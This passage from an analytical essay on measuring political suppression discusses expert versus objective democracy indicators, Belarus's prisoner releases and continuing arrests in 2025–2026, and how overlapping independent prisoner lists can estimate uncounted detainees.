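The report on El Salvador described "significant human rights abuses" in 2023. A year later, as Lawfare points out, it found "no credible reports" of any, although the state of emergency under which police had arrested tens of thousands of people was still in force. Anyone who scored the two reports by the old rules would have recorded a dramatic improvement.

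### Counting democracy or judging it

A related dispute is whether democracy is declining around the world. By Freedom House's ratings, which rely on analysts' judgements, freedom has declined for 20 years in a row. In 2025, its ratings fell for 54 countries and rose for 35.

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at indicators that require little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic because so many people were talking about democratic decline. But they say they can't rule out that leaders now undermine democracy in subtler ways.

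The second possibility matters most for measuring suppression. Suppose a government closes the country's last independent newspaper. The number of journalists in jail may fall because nobody is left to write the articles that used to lead to arrest. An expert who knows the country would lower the country's rating, while this objective indicator would improve. Relying only on objective indicators would have the same problem as friction metrics.

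Experts could still be biased, and the replies to Little and Meng are only partly reassuring. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports that American political scientists who had coded for V-Dem, the democracy dataset, were no more pessimistic about American democracy than other experts. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't a direct test, since all the experts might share the same mood. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Gorokhovskaia (2024), who works at Freedom House, disputes that an American media echo chamber explains the ratings given by Freedom House's analysts.

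In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by using observable features of each country to predict the scores that experts would give it. The predictions also showed some backsliding, but it was later and milder than in some of the original ratings. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng stress that everyone in the debate agrees democracy is retreating in at least some countries. For someone judging one quiet country, the global average matters less than why expert ratings and observable measures differ there.

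### Belarus in September 2026

Belarus is a useful test because its government has been freeing political prisoners while arresting new ones. After the 2020 presidential election, which rights groups widely called rigged, weeks of protests nearly toppled Alexander Lukashenko, who had ruled since 1994. He has since locked up thousands of opponents and protesters, according to Dawn's *Belarus frees two opposition leaders under deal brokered by US* (2025). Protests on that scale have not returned, so counting protests would make Belarus appear much improved.

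The releases also look encouraging. Lukashenko freed 123 prisoners in December 2025 and, according to Babel's *Lukashenko released 250 political prisoners after US delegation visit*, another 250 in March 2026. The United States eased sanctions around the time of both releases. Human Rights Watch's *Twenty-Five Political Prisoners Released, Deported from Belarus* (2026) describes the arrival of a further 25 people in Lithuania in September.

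Speaking out remains dangerous, however. Human Rights Watch counts at least 886 political prisoners still in jail and says the authorities detain dozens more people every month. The Belarusian rights group Viasna recognised 362 more political prisoners between the March release and mid-September, Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service reports. Some of them may have been in custody before March, because recognition can come well after an arrest. Even so, 362 is more than the number Lukashenko freed in March, the largest of the three releases.

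Many of the people Lukashenko freed also had to leave Belarus. TRT World's *More than 100 prisoners freed by Belarus sent to Ukraine* reports that 114 went to Ukraine in December, and the deportations in March and September bring the total to at least 154 of the 398 people in the three releases. A count of prisoners falls by one whether the government deports a jailed critic or a court clears her and she goes back to work. Lukashenko allowed 235 people to stay in March, but a pardon is not an admission that the state was wrong to imprison them.

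Nobody can apply the other checks properly. A survey about police abuse would put respondents at risk, and the government has not lifted the penalties for dissent. Lukashenko denies that there is any political persecution. The available evidence therefore points strongly towards suppression, although release is a real gain for each freed prisoner. *The Belarus bargaining trap* (Baradzin, 2026) likewise warns against being misled by the releases while the International Criminal Court investigates alleged crimes against humanity by Belarus.

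### When the ruler controls the checks too

The checks may fail in the places that need them most. A ruler who can silence complainants can probably also choose the pollsters, appoint the ombudsman and keep doctors out of the prisons. Russia has banned Human Rights Watch as "undesirable". In Belarus, Viasna's founder, Ales Bialiatski, spent 1,613 days in prison before his release in December.

The United Nations Human Rights Council reviews every member state's record, and it set the order by lottery, which lets researchers compare similar countries before and after a review. Reviews appear to make governments more likely to release political prisoners and prosecute officials, but less likely to set up truth commissions. This fits the idea that governments under review make concessions that are easy to see while avoiding inquiries that might uncover more.

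Independent groups can correct a dishonest official count. Viasna can list prisoners whose existence Lukashenko denies, because relatives, lawyers and former cellmates know who they are. Comparing several independent lists can also give some idea of how many prisoners are missing from all of them. Suppose one group lists 600 prisoners, another lists 500, and 400 names appear on both. The second group found two-thirds of the people on the first list, so if it also found two-thirds of all prisoners, there are 750. The two lists contain 700 different names, which leaves about 50 people whom neither group found.

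This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a prisoner more likely to be on the other. If some families are too frightened to talk to anyone, their relatives will be missing from both lists, and the true total will be higher than 750. Collecting data independently can't make frightened people talk, and it may endanger those who do. Human rights groups also tend to know most about abuses in countries with many local activists, so the most thoroughly silenced countries can look better than they are.

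Outside collectors are not necessarily impartial either. Exiled opponents may want the count of prisoners to be high, and a foreign government that has traded sanctions relief for releases may want the count of releases to be high. The American envoy to Belarus, John Coale, recently claimed that his side had secured the release of 700–800 people. The earlier figure was 500, and Radio Liberty's Belarusian service went back through the releases to check his claim.

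Analysts can at least stop rewarding a government for blocking the checks. Suppose the mayor bans the survey and publishes only the number of complaints, 1,800. If the reporting ratio could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45, the number of felt wrongs could be anywhere from 4,000 to 36,000. An analyst who publishes that range gives the mayor no credit for the fall in complaints. The mayor can narrow the range by letting the surveyors back in, but only if residents believe it is safe to answer them.
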